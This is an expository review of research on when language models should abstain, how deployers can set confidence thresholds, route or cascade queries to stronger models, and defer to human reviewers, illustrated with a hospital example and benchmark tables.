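A deployer comparing models may not know yet how serious their errors will be, or may have many kinds of query, with errors more serious in some than in others. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for this situation, the Behavioral Alignment Score, which averages the results of the abstention rule over every threshold from 0 to 1.

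For a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 and the matching penalty for a wrong answer is *t*/(1 − *t*). A model that states a confidence of *s* answers at every threshold up to *s* and abstains above it. Integrating over thresholds from 0 to *s* gives a total score of *s* for a right answer and *s* + ln(1 − *s*), which is negative, for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
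|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |

A model that never answers scores zero. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected score is highest when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right, so it can't raise its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

The score can distinguish models with similar results on the usual measures. On SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers came with near-certain confidence. A deployer with a 95% threshold would pass those wrong answers to the nurse.

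All twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested scored below zero on SimpleQA, so someone who relied on their confidence would on average have done better to ignore the models. They all scored above zero on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, but that exam was much easier for them, so the contrast is weak evidence of a difference between factual and reasoning-heavy queries.

Recalibrating the ratings on marked answers raised Llama's SimpleQA score from −2.97 to 0.02. Llama got 19.4% of the questions right, and a model that stated 19.4% confidence in every answer would also score 0.02. The recalibrated ratings were no longer misleading, but they added almost nothing to what the average accuracy already showed.

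The score gives every threshold equal weight, including thresholds below 50% that no hospital would use. Wu and colleagues allow for other weightings, and a deployer that can estimate a range for its costs should use a weighting that covers only that range. A deployer that knows its costs can calculate the total cost, as in the example above.

### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

If a model could apply the abstention rule itself, a deployer would only have to state the penalty in the prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, using a method they call RiskEval. They told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned nothing, and they varied λ from 0.1 to 100. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), school mathematics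 problems (GSM8K) and expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and stated their confidence with each answer.

Raising the penalty hardly changed how often the models answered. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered nearly every question. Their confidence didn't change either, which is correct, since a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. Instructing the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

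Wang and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if software had applied the rule to the same stated confidence. The table shows average results for penalties of 10 or more. Points are divided by 1 + λ so that results can be compared across penalties, and never answering scores zero.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam: model decides | Humanity's Last Exam: software decides | GPQA Diamond: model decides | GPQA Diamond: software decides |
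|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 | −0.149 | −0.058 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the software recovered most of the loss for four of these five models and 40% of it for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But every model still scored below zero, so never answering would have been better. The models' stated confidence was much too high. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence averaged 89%, with an ECE of about 0.50, and many of its wrong answers evidently cleared even a strict threshold. When software compares raw confidence ratings with a threshold, errors in the ratings cause errors in its decisions.

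A model's underconfidence also carries over when software enforces the rule. GPT-5 nano stated about 81% confidence on the school mathematics problems but got nearly all of them right. Averaged over all penalties, enforcing the rule lowered its score slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425, because the software withheld correct answers.

The prompt may have discouraged abstention, because it told the models to provide their "best answer" and left them to work out the threshold from the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, avoided both problems by stating the threshold as a percentage and, in some versions of the prompt, limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". Moon tested twelve small open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on factual questions.

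At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. A deployer who saw the jump from 20% to 91% could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the threshold.

Moon also looked for decisions that no consistent rule could produce, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. One model did this on 40% of the questions. In another test, he gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare two percentages. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. Estimating confidence is therefore not these models' only difficulty, because they also fail to use an estimate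 given in the prompt.

Larger models do somewhat better. In an earlier case study by Kalai and colleagues, which Moon's test builds on, four frontier models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, though, all four still scored lower than they would have by never answering.

### Sensible decisions from bad estimates

The conclusion of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) seems to contradict RiskEval. The researchers offered models nine contracts in sequence, each to write a short Python program. A model earned $1 for a working program and lost $1 for a faulty one. Before each contract, it could see how its earlier ones had turned out, and it estimated its chance of success before accepting or declining. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them, so accepting every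 contract, or none, would earn nothing on average.

All the models overestimated their chances of success, even after repeated failures, but their decisions were approximately rational given those estimates. With few exceptions, each model accepted contracts when its estimated chance of success was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. The models were also risk-averse, declining some contracts that had a positive expected profit by their own estimates.

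With experience, some models made better decisions even though they got no better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, accepted far too many contracts at first, but by the fifth contract it accepted only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour, and its profits stayed near zero.

The two studies can both be right, mainly because they tested different things. Barkan and colleagues found the threshold that best fitted each model's decisions and checked how consistently the model kept to it. Wang and colleagues compared each decision with the threshold that the stated penalty required. A model with a fixed threshold of its own would pass the first test and fail the second.

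Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence is at least 60%, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the right threshold is 50%, so the model wrongly declines only the questions it rates between 50% and 60%. With a penalty of 100, the right threshold is 99%, so it wrongly answers everything it rates between 60% and 99%. Barkan and colleagues kept the penalty at $1 throughout, so they couldn't have seen this failure. The RiskEval results also fit the explanation. On the two harder sets of questions, the models' decisions mostly matched the rule at penalties up to 5 but differed sharply from it at penalties of 10 or more.

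The contract models declined many tasks while the RiskEval models declined hardly any, which a fixed threshold alone doesn't explain. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. With the contract prompt, models had to decide before starting work and were strongly encouraged to decline any contract they weren't confident about. With the RiskEval prompt, they had to give an answer and a confidence, and decide whether to abstain, all at once. Moon describes earlier tests on multiple-choice questions in which frontier models also chose better when they made the decision separately. Offering the same contracts with penalties from $1 to $100 would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt and how much from the size of the penalty.

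### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Even if models ignore penalties, their abstentions can still depend on confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows that they do in Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers measured how the model's internal states differed between questions where it was more and less confident, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% when its state was shifted toward low confidence, and 7.0% when it was shifted toward high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence between the answers and the option to abstain, and about a quarter from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

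But abstaining more often made Gemma only slightly more accurate. When it answered 93% of the questions, 53.7% of its answers were right. When it answered 33.5%, 59.2% were right. This model's confidence controls whether it answers, but is only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

In the same study, the researchers also told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence. Unlike Moon's small models, these four abstained more as the level rose, although none applied it exactly. GPT-4o was much too cautious. At a stated threshold of 46%, it abstained about half the time when its confidence (measured from token probabilities and recalibrated) was 80%. Given the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro reword the prompt in 20 ways. With 13 of these versions, Gemma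 abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the version with the highest rate. A deployer who states a 70% threshold in a prompt therefore can't assume that the model will follow it, or that two models will respond to it in the same way.

### Declining after reflection

The abstention experiment by Bhattacharyya and colleagues shows how much a prompt that states no threshold or penalty can improve a model's decisions about whether to answer. The table gives each model's accuracy on the questions it answered, including when it could decline without reflecting first and when it reflected on only one rating.

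| Model | Had to answer | Could decline | Reflected on confidence | Reflected on effort | Reflected on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 53.2% |

For Claude, permission to decline accounts for 4 of the 13.3 points gained, and reflection accounts for the rest. For GPT, reflection added almost no gain beyond that from permission. Claude also got better at choosing which questions to decline. The F1 score for these choices, which combines the share of declined questions it would have got wrong with the share of its errors that it avoided, rose from 0.32 to 0.58.

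Even Claude's best result is far from what a hospital needs. By the abstention rule, an accuracy of 41.5% makes answering worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. The questions were deliberately hard, so the model would do better on ordinary queries, but nothing in the experiment suggests that reflection would match its decisions about whether to answer to any particular level of harm from a wrong answer.

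When Gemini and the open models Qwen and Llama reflected before answering, their ratings helped to separate questions they would get right from ones they would get wrong, but the models rarely acted on those ratings. This favours leaving the decision to software, which could have used the same ratings to withhold the weakest answers.

### Applying the threshold in software

The evidence favours leaving the decision to the software. It applies the threshold the deployer sets for each type of query and band of harm, and the deployer can change that threshold when costs change without rewording a prompt or retraining a model. With a fixed set of ratings, raising the threshold never makes the software accept more answers. Moon's models did not show this consistency. Each decision also leaves a record of the rating and threshold used.

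The main alternative to setting a threshold is training the model itself to decide when to answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. In four versions of reinforcement learning, the model learned to answer or reply "IDK", with penalties for mistakes. In the threshold approach, the original model always wrote an answer, and a separate selector estimated the chance that it was right. The software released the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. The researchers trained the selector on 8,000 answers that a program had marked right or wrong.

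They compared the selector with a simpler filter, which asked the original model whether its answer was true and recalibrated the probability it gave to "True". On trivia questions, at thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of released answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. The selector must have ranked answers better, because changing the filter's threshold could not have both increased coverage and reduced errors. The reinforcement learning produced no consistent gains, but each training run used only 504 questions, so larger runs might do better.

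The selector did poorly on new questions. Terven and colleagues calibrated it on the trivia questions and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, where it did better than the simple filter but worse than never answering. Moon found a similar weakness. A software threshold calibrated on the questions he was testing beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. But when he calibrated it on trivia and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, it did worse than that line at 75%.

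All of these sets would carry the same "factual" label in a router. A hospital therefore can't borrow a threshold from a public benchmark just because both involve factual questions. It has to use its own marked answers to measure what share of each type is right at each rating, then set the threshold where that share reaches the level its costs require. If few answers received a particular rating, it should pool neighbouring ratings, since three right answers out of three don't show that answers rated 8 are always right.

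The model can still influence routing, but only towards deferral. If it declines a query, the software should defer that query whatever the rating, but its willingness to answer should never override a low rating. The deployer should measure how often the model declines before adopting this rule. In Moon's tests, with a prompt that named "I abstain" as a possible reply, the rule would have sent about nine in ten factual questions to a reviewer.

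## Sending queries to a stronger model

A stronger model is usually the cheapest place to send a deferred query. It replies in seconds or minutes and costs cents, whereas a pharmacist or physician costs dollars. The software can send the query there immediately or use a cascade, in which a small model drafts an answer first and the stronger model gets the query only if that draft looks unreliable.

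### Routing first or drafting first

A router must choose a model using only the query and whatever the deployer knows about where it came from. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, measured how much that limits it. They took the share of questions that at least one model in a group gets right and subtracted the accuracy of the best single model, which gives the most that choosing a model for each question could gain. They proved that even the best possible router gains between nothing and that amount, depending on how well the information it has predicts which model will succeed.

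Of eight small models tested, the best answered 60.7% of MMLU exam questions correctly, while at least one of the eight was right on 91.3%. Always choosing a model that was right, when there was one, would therefore have gained about 31 points over the best single model. The best router that read only the prompt gained 2.3 points. On the four reported sets of questions, such routers recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the possible gain.

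A draft answer gives the judge evidence that the query alone can't, such as a metformin dose far outside the usual range. The judge still has to detect the error, and a poor judge can make a cascade worse than no cascade. For *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 400,000 answers from 33 models on 21 datasets, so that researchers can test a routing method without running the models again. One method they tested was FrugalGPT, a cascade in which the cheap model Qwen3-235B drafted an answer, a trained scorer rated it, and GPT-5 took over if the score was low. The cascade averaged 59.7% across ten datasets at a little under half the cost of GPT-5 alone, which averaged 66.0%. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 alone got 84.3% right and the cascade got 59.7%, one point better than Qwen3-235B alone. The recorded costs imply that the scorer sent only about one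 in eight of these science questions to GPT-5, although Qwen3-235B got four in ten wrong.

Cascades also answer some queries twice, which adds to their cost. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) estimate the cost of a call by multiplying the model's size in billions of parameters by the sum of the tokens it reads and five times the tokens it writes. For example, a model with 1 billion parameters might draft for one with 8 billion, with 100 tokens in the question and 300 in the answer.

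| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model drafts an answer | 1 × (100 + 5 × 300) | 1,600 |
| Large model checks the draft with a one-token verdict | 8 × (400 + 5 × 1) | 3,240 |
| Large model writes its own answer | 8 × (100 + 5 × 300) | 12,800 |

An accepted draft costs 4,840 and a deferred query costs 17,640, compared with 12,800 for sending the query straight to the large model. The cascade therefore saves money only if it defers fewer than about 62% of queries. If the small model checks its own draft, the check costs 405 and the limit rises to 84%.

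The more expensive check can still be better value. On easy school science questions, when the large model checked the small model's answers, each unit of extra spending raised accuracy by 118% more than when the large model answered every question. When the small model checked its own answers, the gain per unit was 4% smaller than when the large model answered everything, which is well within the margin of error. On medical exam questions, neither checker gave a clear benefit.

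A cascade also makes people wait, because someone whose query the software defers must wait for the draft, the check and the second answer. Even an accepted draft can't appear as the model writes it, because the software may still withhold it. A router adds only its own delay, usually well under a second. The choice of stronger model can affect the wait more than either method does. On a set of customer-service tasks that involve using tools, Li and colleagues estimated that two models with similar accuracy and cost took 262 and 32 seconds to respond.

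The query's label therefore helps decide whether to use a cascade or send the query straight to the stronger model. Most factual drafts are short, and the software will accept most of them, so a cascade wastes little. Reasoning-heavy drafts are long and fail more often, and a small model's self-report may miss many of the failures. A deployer who expects to defer most reasoning-heavy queries should skip the draft.

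### Self-REF, a small model trained to flag its own errors

A cascade depends on a good signal from the small model, and training is one way to get it. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents a training method called Self-REF. It requires a small model that the deployer can retrain and a set of questions with known answers.

1. The small model answers every training question, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
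2. The program adds a new token to the end of each answer, "confident" if it was right and "unconfident" if it was wrong. It can leave out some of the wrong answers to keep the two groups in proportion.
3. The small model trains on these examples. Training skips the text of the wrong answers, so the model learns to put "unconfident" after a mistake without learning to make the mistake.
4. In use, the model writes an answer, and the software reads the probability it gives to each of the two tokens. The score is the probability of "confident" divided by the sum of both. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give a score of 0.75.
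5. If the score is below the threshold, the software sends the query to the larger model. Otherwise the user gets the small model's answer.

Unlike a stated rating, this score can take any value between 0 and 1, so a deployer can set the threshold at almost any level of coverage.

Chuang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B this way, with Llama3-70B as the stronger model. The table shows the share of queries the system had to defer to the larger model to match the accuracy of sending it every query, so lower is better.

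| | MMLU | OpenbookQA (school science) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MedQA (medical exam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Llama3-70B alone | 73.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 62.2% |
| Deferred with Self-REF | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |
| Deferred with token probabilities after ordinary fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Deferred with stated confidence, no training | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |

With a second small model, Mistral-7B, Self-REF had to defer 50% to 75%.

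The third row is the fairest comparison because ordinary fine-tuning, like Self-REF, also taught the small model the subject. The 70B model got no such training, which made its accuracy easier to match. Compared with that row, Self-REF roughly halved deferral on the two broad exams but hardly reduced it on mathematics. This fits the idea that self-reports work less well on reasoning, though four datasets can't establish it. The examples Chuang and colleagues picked out also fit this idea. The model correctly flagged its wrong answer about the difference between male and female catheters, but it was confident in a wrong count of the clock cycles a processor needs for a calculation. They also found confident errors on questions of legal theory.

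The combined system was up to 2.03 times as fast as Llama3-70B alone. Llama3-70B took 0.292 seconds per token, and the combined system averaged about 0.144 on MMLU. Those figures imply that the small model adds about 0.03 seconds per token to every query, so a deferred query takes roughly 10% longer than one sent straight to the larger model. The measurements leave out network delays, which could matter if the small model runs in the hospital and the large one in a distant data centre.

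A better-calibrated signal can require more deferral. On MMLU, the token probabilities had a much better Brier score than Self-REF (0.206 against 0.320) but required more than twice as much deferral. A deployer choosing between signals should compare the share of queries each one defers at the accuracy the deployer needs.

Self-REF also needs training questions close to the real ones. When Chuang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on OpenbookQA and tested it on MMLU, the share of questions it had to defer rose from 39% to 70%. They call the loss slight, which is fair for Mistral, whose share rose from 70% to 75%, but Llama lost half of the saving. The Llama 3 models date from 2024, so the comparison between methods is more useful today than the accuracy figures.

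### Adding a person as the third tier

In June 2025, Fanconi and van der Schaar tested a cascade of a small model, a larger model and a person. The system asks a model whether the small model's draft answer is correct, takes the probability of "yes", and corrects it using 100 marked examples. If the resulting confidence is too low, the larger model answers instead. If the confidence estimate itself is too uncertain, the question goes to the person. Each time a question goes to the person, the system receives the right answer and adjusts its thresholds.

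One experiment ran 1,000 questions from each of four datasets through a cascade from Llama 1B to Llama 8B. It assigned a penalty of 1 to each wrong answer, 0.1 to each referral to a person, and a very small amount to computing. The cascade had a lower total penalty than either model alone backed by a person on three datasets: the easy and hard sets of ARC school science questions, and MedMCQA, which contains Indian medical entrance questions. It showed no clear gain on MedQA, which draws on US medical board exams.

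Fanconi and van der Schaar suggest that poor confidence estimates and the difficulty of MedQA caused the problem. Poor confidence estimates can't be the whole explanation, because they were just as poor on MedMCQA. Even when the larger model did the checking, the benefit per unit of cost was 5.6% on MedQA and −3.7% on MedMCQA, with a standard error of about 9 points on each.

Another possible explanation is the penalty for asking the person. If it is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the person should get every question that the models have more than a 10% chance of getting wrong. Llama3-70B got only 62.2% of MedQA right in the Self-REF tests, and an 8B model would probably do worse. On such a dataset, the person should answer nearly every question, so a second model in between adds cost with little benefit.

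The rule for calling the person may have made this worse. It depends on how uncertain the system's confidence estimate is, regardless of whether the estimate is high or low. If the system estimates with little uncertainty that the larger model has a 40% chance of being right, the answer goes out without a person being called. A hospital that copies the design should set a minimum confidence for the larger model too.

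Neither of these explains the better results on MedMCQA, since it is also hard for small models. MedQA questions typically describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step, while many MedMCQA questions test recall. The results may therefore differ because MedQA needs more reasoning, but that is a guess from two datasets. The experiment also used a stand-in for the person that always gave the correct answer, which makes the third tier look better than it would be on a hospital ward.

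### What a learned router adds to a simple table

Instead of using a learned router, a deployer could write a table that assigns a model to each type of task. LLMRouterBench allows a direct comparison of the two approaches because it includes the score of a perfect table. Li and colleagues tested routers on a group of 20 small models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters and a group of 13 large models including GPT-5.

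| How the system chooses a model | Small models, 15 datasets | Large models, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The same model for everything | 68.01% | 65.96% |
| Best router tested | 71.94% | 68.58% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.10% | 69.16% |
| Best model for each query | 91.64% | 85.66% |

The choices in the last two rows were made in hindsight. A real table, based on past results, would score a little lower than the third row, and using it would require knowing which dataset each question came from, which the routers had to infer from the text. But the routers could pick a different model for every question, and none of them beat the table on average. With small models, the table gains 5.1 points over a single model and the best router gains 3.9, out of a possible 23.6.

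The two are so close because the best router, Avengers, is also a table, with rows that a program defined. It groups past queries by meaning into 64 clusters and assigns each cluster to the model that did best on it. More elaborate routers, some with billions of trained parameters, did no better. Several, including a commercial router from OpenRouter, did worse than using GPT-5 for everything.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found the same pattern in 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the five simply finds the most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on those. Two good routers could choose different models for as many as 70% of queries and still reach almost the same accuracy, because each made the better choice on about as many of those queries as the other.

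All the routers scored at least 10.6 points below what a perfect choice of model for each query would achieve, mostly because of questions that only a few models could answer. On those questions, the routers kept picking the models that were best overall. Lu and colleagues tried to fix this with a larger text encoder, end-to-end training and more than ten times as much data (about 300,000 questions), which together added 1.24 points. They suggest giving the router evidence from a first attempt, such as part of an answer or the model's confidence in it, as a cascade does.

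*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) examines why simple routing methods do so well. Most routers turn a query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. On two benchmarks, over 95% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours came from the same family of tasks, such as school mathematics, so the router was in effect recognising the task. A plain lookup given the task family was competitive with the learned routers.

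Routing by nearest neighbours worked less well on unfamiliar tasks. When Torti and colleagues removed a whole family of tasks from the training data, the nearest neighbours of that family's queries came mostly from one other family, often the wrong one to learn from. Using those neighbours to choose a model did no better than always using the best single model. On a score that subtracts cost from accuracy, the router got 0.6615 on one benchmark and 0.7529 on the other, while the best single model got 0.6618 and 0.7575. Replacing the embedding with the hidden state of a language model that had read the query raised the router's scores to 0.7007 and 0.7731. But when cost was ignored, no router they tested beat the best single model on unfamiliar tasks.

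A table is the right starting point for most deployers, with a classifier to assign each query's type and a default row for queries that fit none. A learned router is worth using when there are many types, nobody has labelled them, and the traffic is similar to its training data.

On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Qwen3-235B got 53.8% right for $0.20, while GPT-5 got 47.9% right for $57.25. Even a two-row routing table that sent only those questions to Qwen3-235B and everything else to GPT-5 would have raised the average across the ten datasets by 0.6 points and cut the total cost by 14%. This choice also relies on hindsight, but it shows that which model is stronger depends on the type of query. Deferring doubtful facts to the model with the best overall score may therefore cost more and produce worse answers.

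### Small models overrate themselves most

In a cascade, the model that decides whether to defer is usually the one least able to judge. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with a much stronger one, GLM-5.2, on command-line tasks such as configuring a server. Before starting a task, each model estimated its chance of success.

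| Model | Overestimate, easier tasks | Overestimate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |

On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A router that deferred to the stronger model only when Qwen3.5-9B's estimate was below 80% would have left this task with Qwen3.5-9B.

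A deployer can correct a constant overestimate by moving the threshold, but the second problem is harder to fix. Small models are worse at recognising a correct solution, even when it is their own. Suvarna and colleagues gave all three models the same 32 attempts at each easier task, all by Qwen3.5-9B, and asked them to pick one that had worked. Random picks succeeded 42% of the time, and perfect picks would have succeeded 85% of the time. The two small models picked a successful attempt 54% and 55% of the time, compared with 65% for GLM-5.2.

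This limits how much money can be saved by letting the small model try again before deferring. With 32 attempts, Tmax-9B solved 84% of the easier tasks at least once, more than GLM-5.2's 73% with a single attempt. But without a reliable way to tell which attempt worked, most of that advantage is lost. Retrying is a good option when a program can test the result. Otherwise, the evidence favours having the stronger model check the draft, as in the school science results. The command-line results cover only three models and are limited evidence about self-reports on a dosing question, where the model rates a finished answer rather than a task with dozens of steps left.

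### When both models make the same mistake

A stronger model is useful in a cascade only if it is right where the weaker one is wrong, and its average accuracy doesn't measure this. Suppose a small model gets 20 of 100 queries wrong and a large one gets 10 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the large model corrects about 18 of the 20. If the large model's 10 errors are all on queries the small model also gets wrong, it corrects only 10, so half of the errors remain even when the system defers exactly the queries the small model gets wrong.

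The accuracies in LLMRouterBench can be used to check how much the 13 large models' errors overlap. If the models erred independently, the share of questions they all miss would be the product of their error rates.

| Questions | All 13 wrong, if errors were independent | All 13 wrong, in fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.3% | 14.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21% | 49.0% |

Much of the overlap must come from questions that are hard for every model, and the count doesn't show whether the models gave the same wrong answer. Either way, a second model in a cascade doesn't help with those questions. The overlap is less visible among the small models tested by Shihab and colleagues, but all eight missed 3% of the school science questions and 14% of the mathematics problems. All these models are from 2025 or earlier. Newer models get more of the questions right, which shrinks the share that all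 of them miss but doesn't make the remaining errors independent.

An outdated dose that appears on thousands of web pages is a likely case, since both models may have learned it.

Running the stronger model on the small model's marked errors shows what share it corrects, and running it on a sample of the small model's right answers shows what share it spoils. The cost rule needs both figures for any reviewer. The second matters more than it seems, because a model call costs so little that deferring nearly every query can look sensible, and the spoiled answers may then be the largest loss.

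### Routers that pass the test and fail in use

A deployer might try many combinations of models and thresholds on a test sample and keep the cheapest one that meets its targets for maximum error rate on answered queries and minimum coverage. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (November 2026), Hu, Zhan and colleagues measured how often that choice still meets the targets on new data. They used recorded answers from 19 task families, building the candidate routers on 20% of the data, testing them on another 20% to choose one, and checking the chosen router on the remaining 60%.

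The cheapest router that met both targets in the test missed at least one of them afterwards in 32.2% of cases. Most of these misses were moderate, and the average excess was 3.15 percentage points.

Choosing the cheapest router that passes a test causes much of the trouble, because a router can pass by luck. Suppose the target is an error rate of 5%, and ten candidates all have a true rate of 5.5%. In a test on 400 answers, each has a bit more than a one in three chance of making 20 errors or fewer and passing. If their results were independent, at least one would pass about 99% of the time, and the deployer would choose a router that misses the target. Real candidates are tested on the same queries, so luck plays a smaller part, but cheap routers tend to have error rates close to the limit, where a little luck is enough to pass.

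A safety margin removes most of the failures. In the table, the rules with a margin also choose, among routers of similar cost, the one furthest from violating the requirement.

| Rule for accepting a router | A router qualified | It missed a target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that meets both targets | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Beats both targets by 5 points | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Beats both targets by 10 points | 86.3% | 1.8% |
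| Beats both targets by 15 points | 82.7% | 0.4% |

This makes the router more expensive. More elaborate statistical tests gave similar trade-offs, so a deployer without a statistician can use a fixed margin. However, the study's targets were loose, permitting error rates of 30% to 70%. A hospital that permits only 2% can't use a margin of 10 points, and would need a much larger test sample for the same assurance.

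Failures of coverage alone were more common than failures of accuracy alone. In a hospital, a coverage failure would mean deferring more queries than planned, with unplanned costs or longer waits. The check also used queries from the same source as the test. Real traffic changes, so the failure rate in use could well be higher.

### When a stronger model can't replace a person

The stronger model has to meet the same standard as the weaker one, which was a 90% chance of being right in the earlier cost example. GPT-5's average accuracy was below 90% on each of the ten datasets in LLMRouterBench. Newer models reach 90% on more kinds of task, but a deployer has to confirm this on its own deferred queries, which are harder than average because the first model struggled with them. Where the stronger model doesn't meet the standard, its answer should go to the reviewer as a better draft instead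 of straight to the user.

Some queries lack the information needed to answer them. The physician who gets the treatment query can order a new kidney test or ask whether the patient has been taking the tablets. A larger model that receives the same text as the smaller one can at best point out what is missing.

Other decisions depend on what the patient wants, such as a longer life or fewer side effects. The routing benchmarks hardly test such choices, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a model can take over these decisions.

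A stronger model is a good choice when the answer is in the text or can be worked out from it, tests show that the stronger model corrects most of the smaller model's errors, and someone can easily fix any mistakes that remain. The staff rota query meets all three conditions, but the treatment query doesn't, so the software should send that one to the physician, with the stronger model's draft attached if the physician finds such drafts useful.

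## Sending queries to human reviewers

Sending a query to a person is worthwhile only if that person, with the time and information available, answers the deferred queries better than the model would. A reviewer with good average accuracy may not do so. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and a pharmacist checks all of them. If the pharmacist corrects 8 of the 20 wrong answers but changes 8 of the 80 right ones to wrong ones, the hospital has paid for 100 reviews and still has 80 right answers.

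The same pharmacist can be useful if the software selects queries better. If it defers only 20 queries, and the model got half of them wrong, the pharmacist, working at the same rates as before, will fix four of the ten wrong answers and spoil one of the ten right ones. But queries that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so the deployer has to test reviewers on deferred queries, just as it would test a stronger model.

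### Modelling the reviewer's mistakes

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil et al., 2026) scores each expert on each query by adding the expected loss from that expert's errors to a fee for consulting the expert. The router picks the expert with the lowest total. It also chooses what extra information to buy for that expert, since the same information may help one person a lot and another hardly at all.

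The table applies this to the treatment query with made-up figures. An error costs $100, asking a pharmacist costs $5, asking a physician costs $12, and fetching the patient's kidney results costs $2.

| Who answers | Chance of error | Expected loss | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30% | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| Pharmacist | 22% | $22 | $5 | $27 |
| Physician | 12% | $12 | $12 | $24 |
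| Pharmacist with kidney results | 10% | $10 | $7 | $17 |
| Physician with kidney results | 9% | $9 | $14 | $23 |

Adding the kidney results changes the best choice from the physician to the pharmacist, because the results remove most of the pharmacist's errors but few of the physician's. Mao also lets an expert's cost vary from query to query, which suits a hospital where asking a consultant costs more at night than at noon.

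As with earlier versions, the error rates are hard to get because few hospitals have records of each expert's answers to the same queries. Montreuil and colleagues tested their method on two datasets, one of which involves retrieving evidence to check facts, so we can learn little about clinicians from the results.

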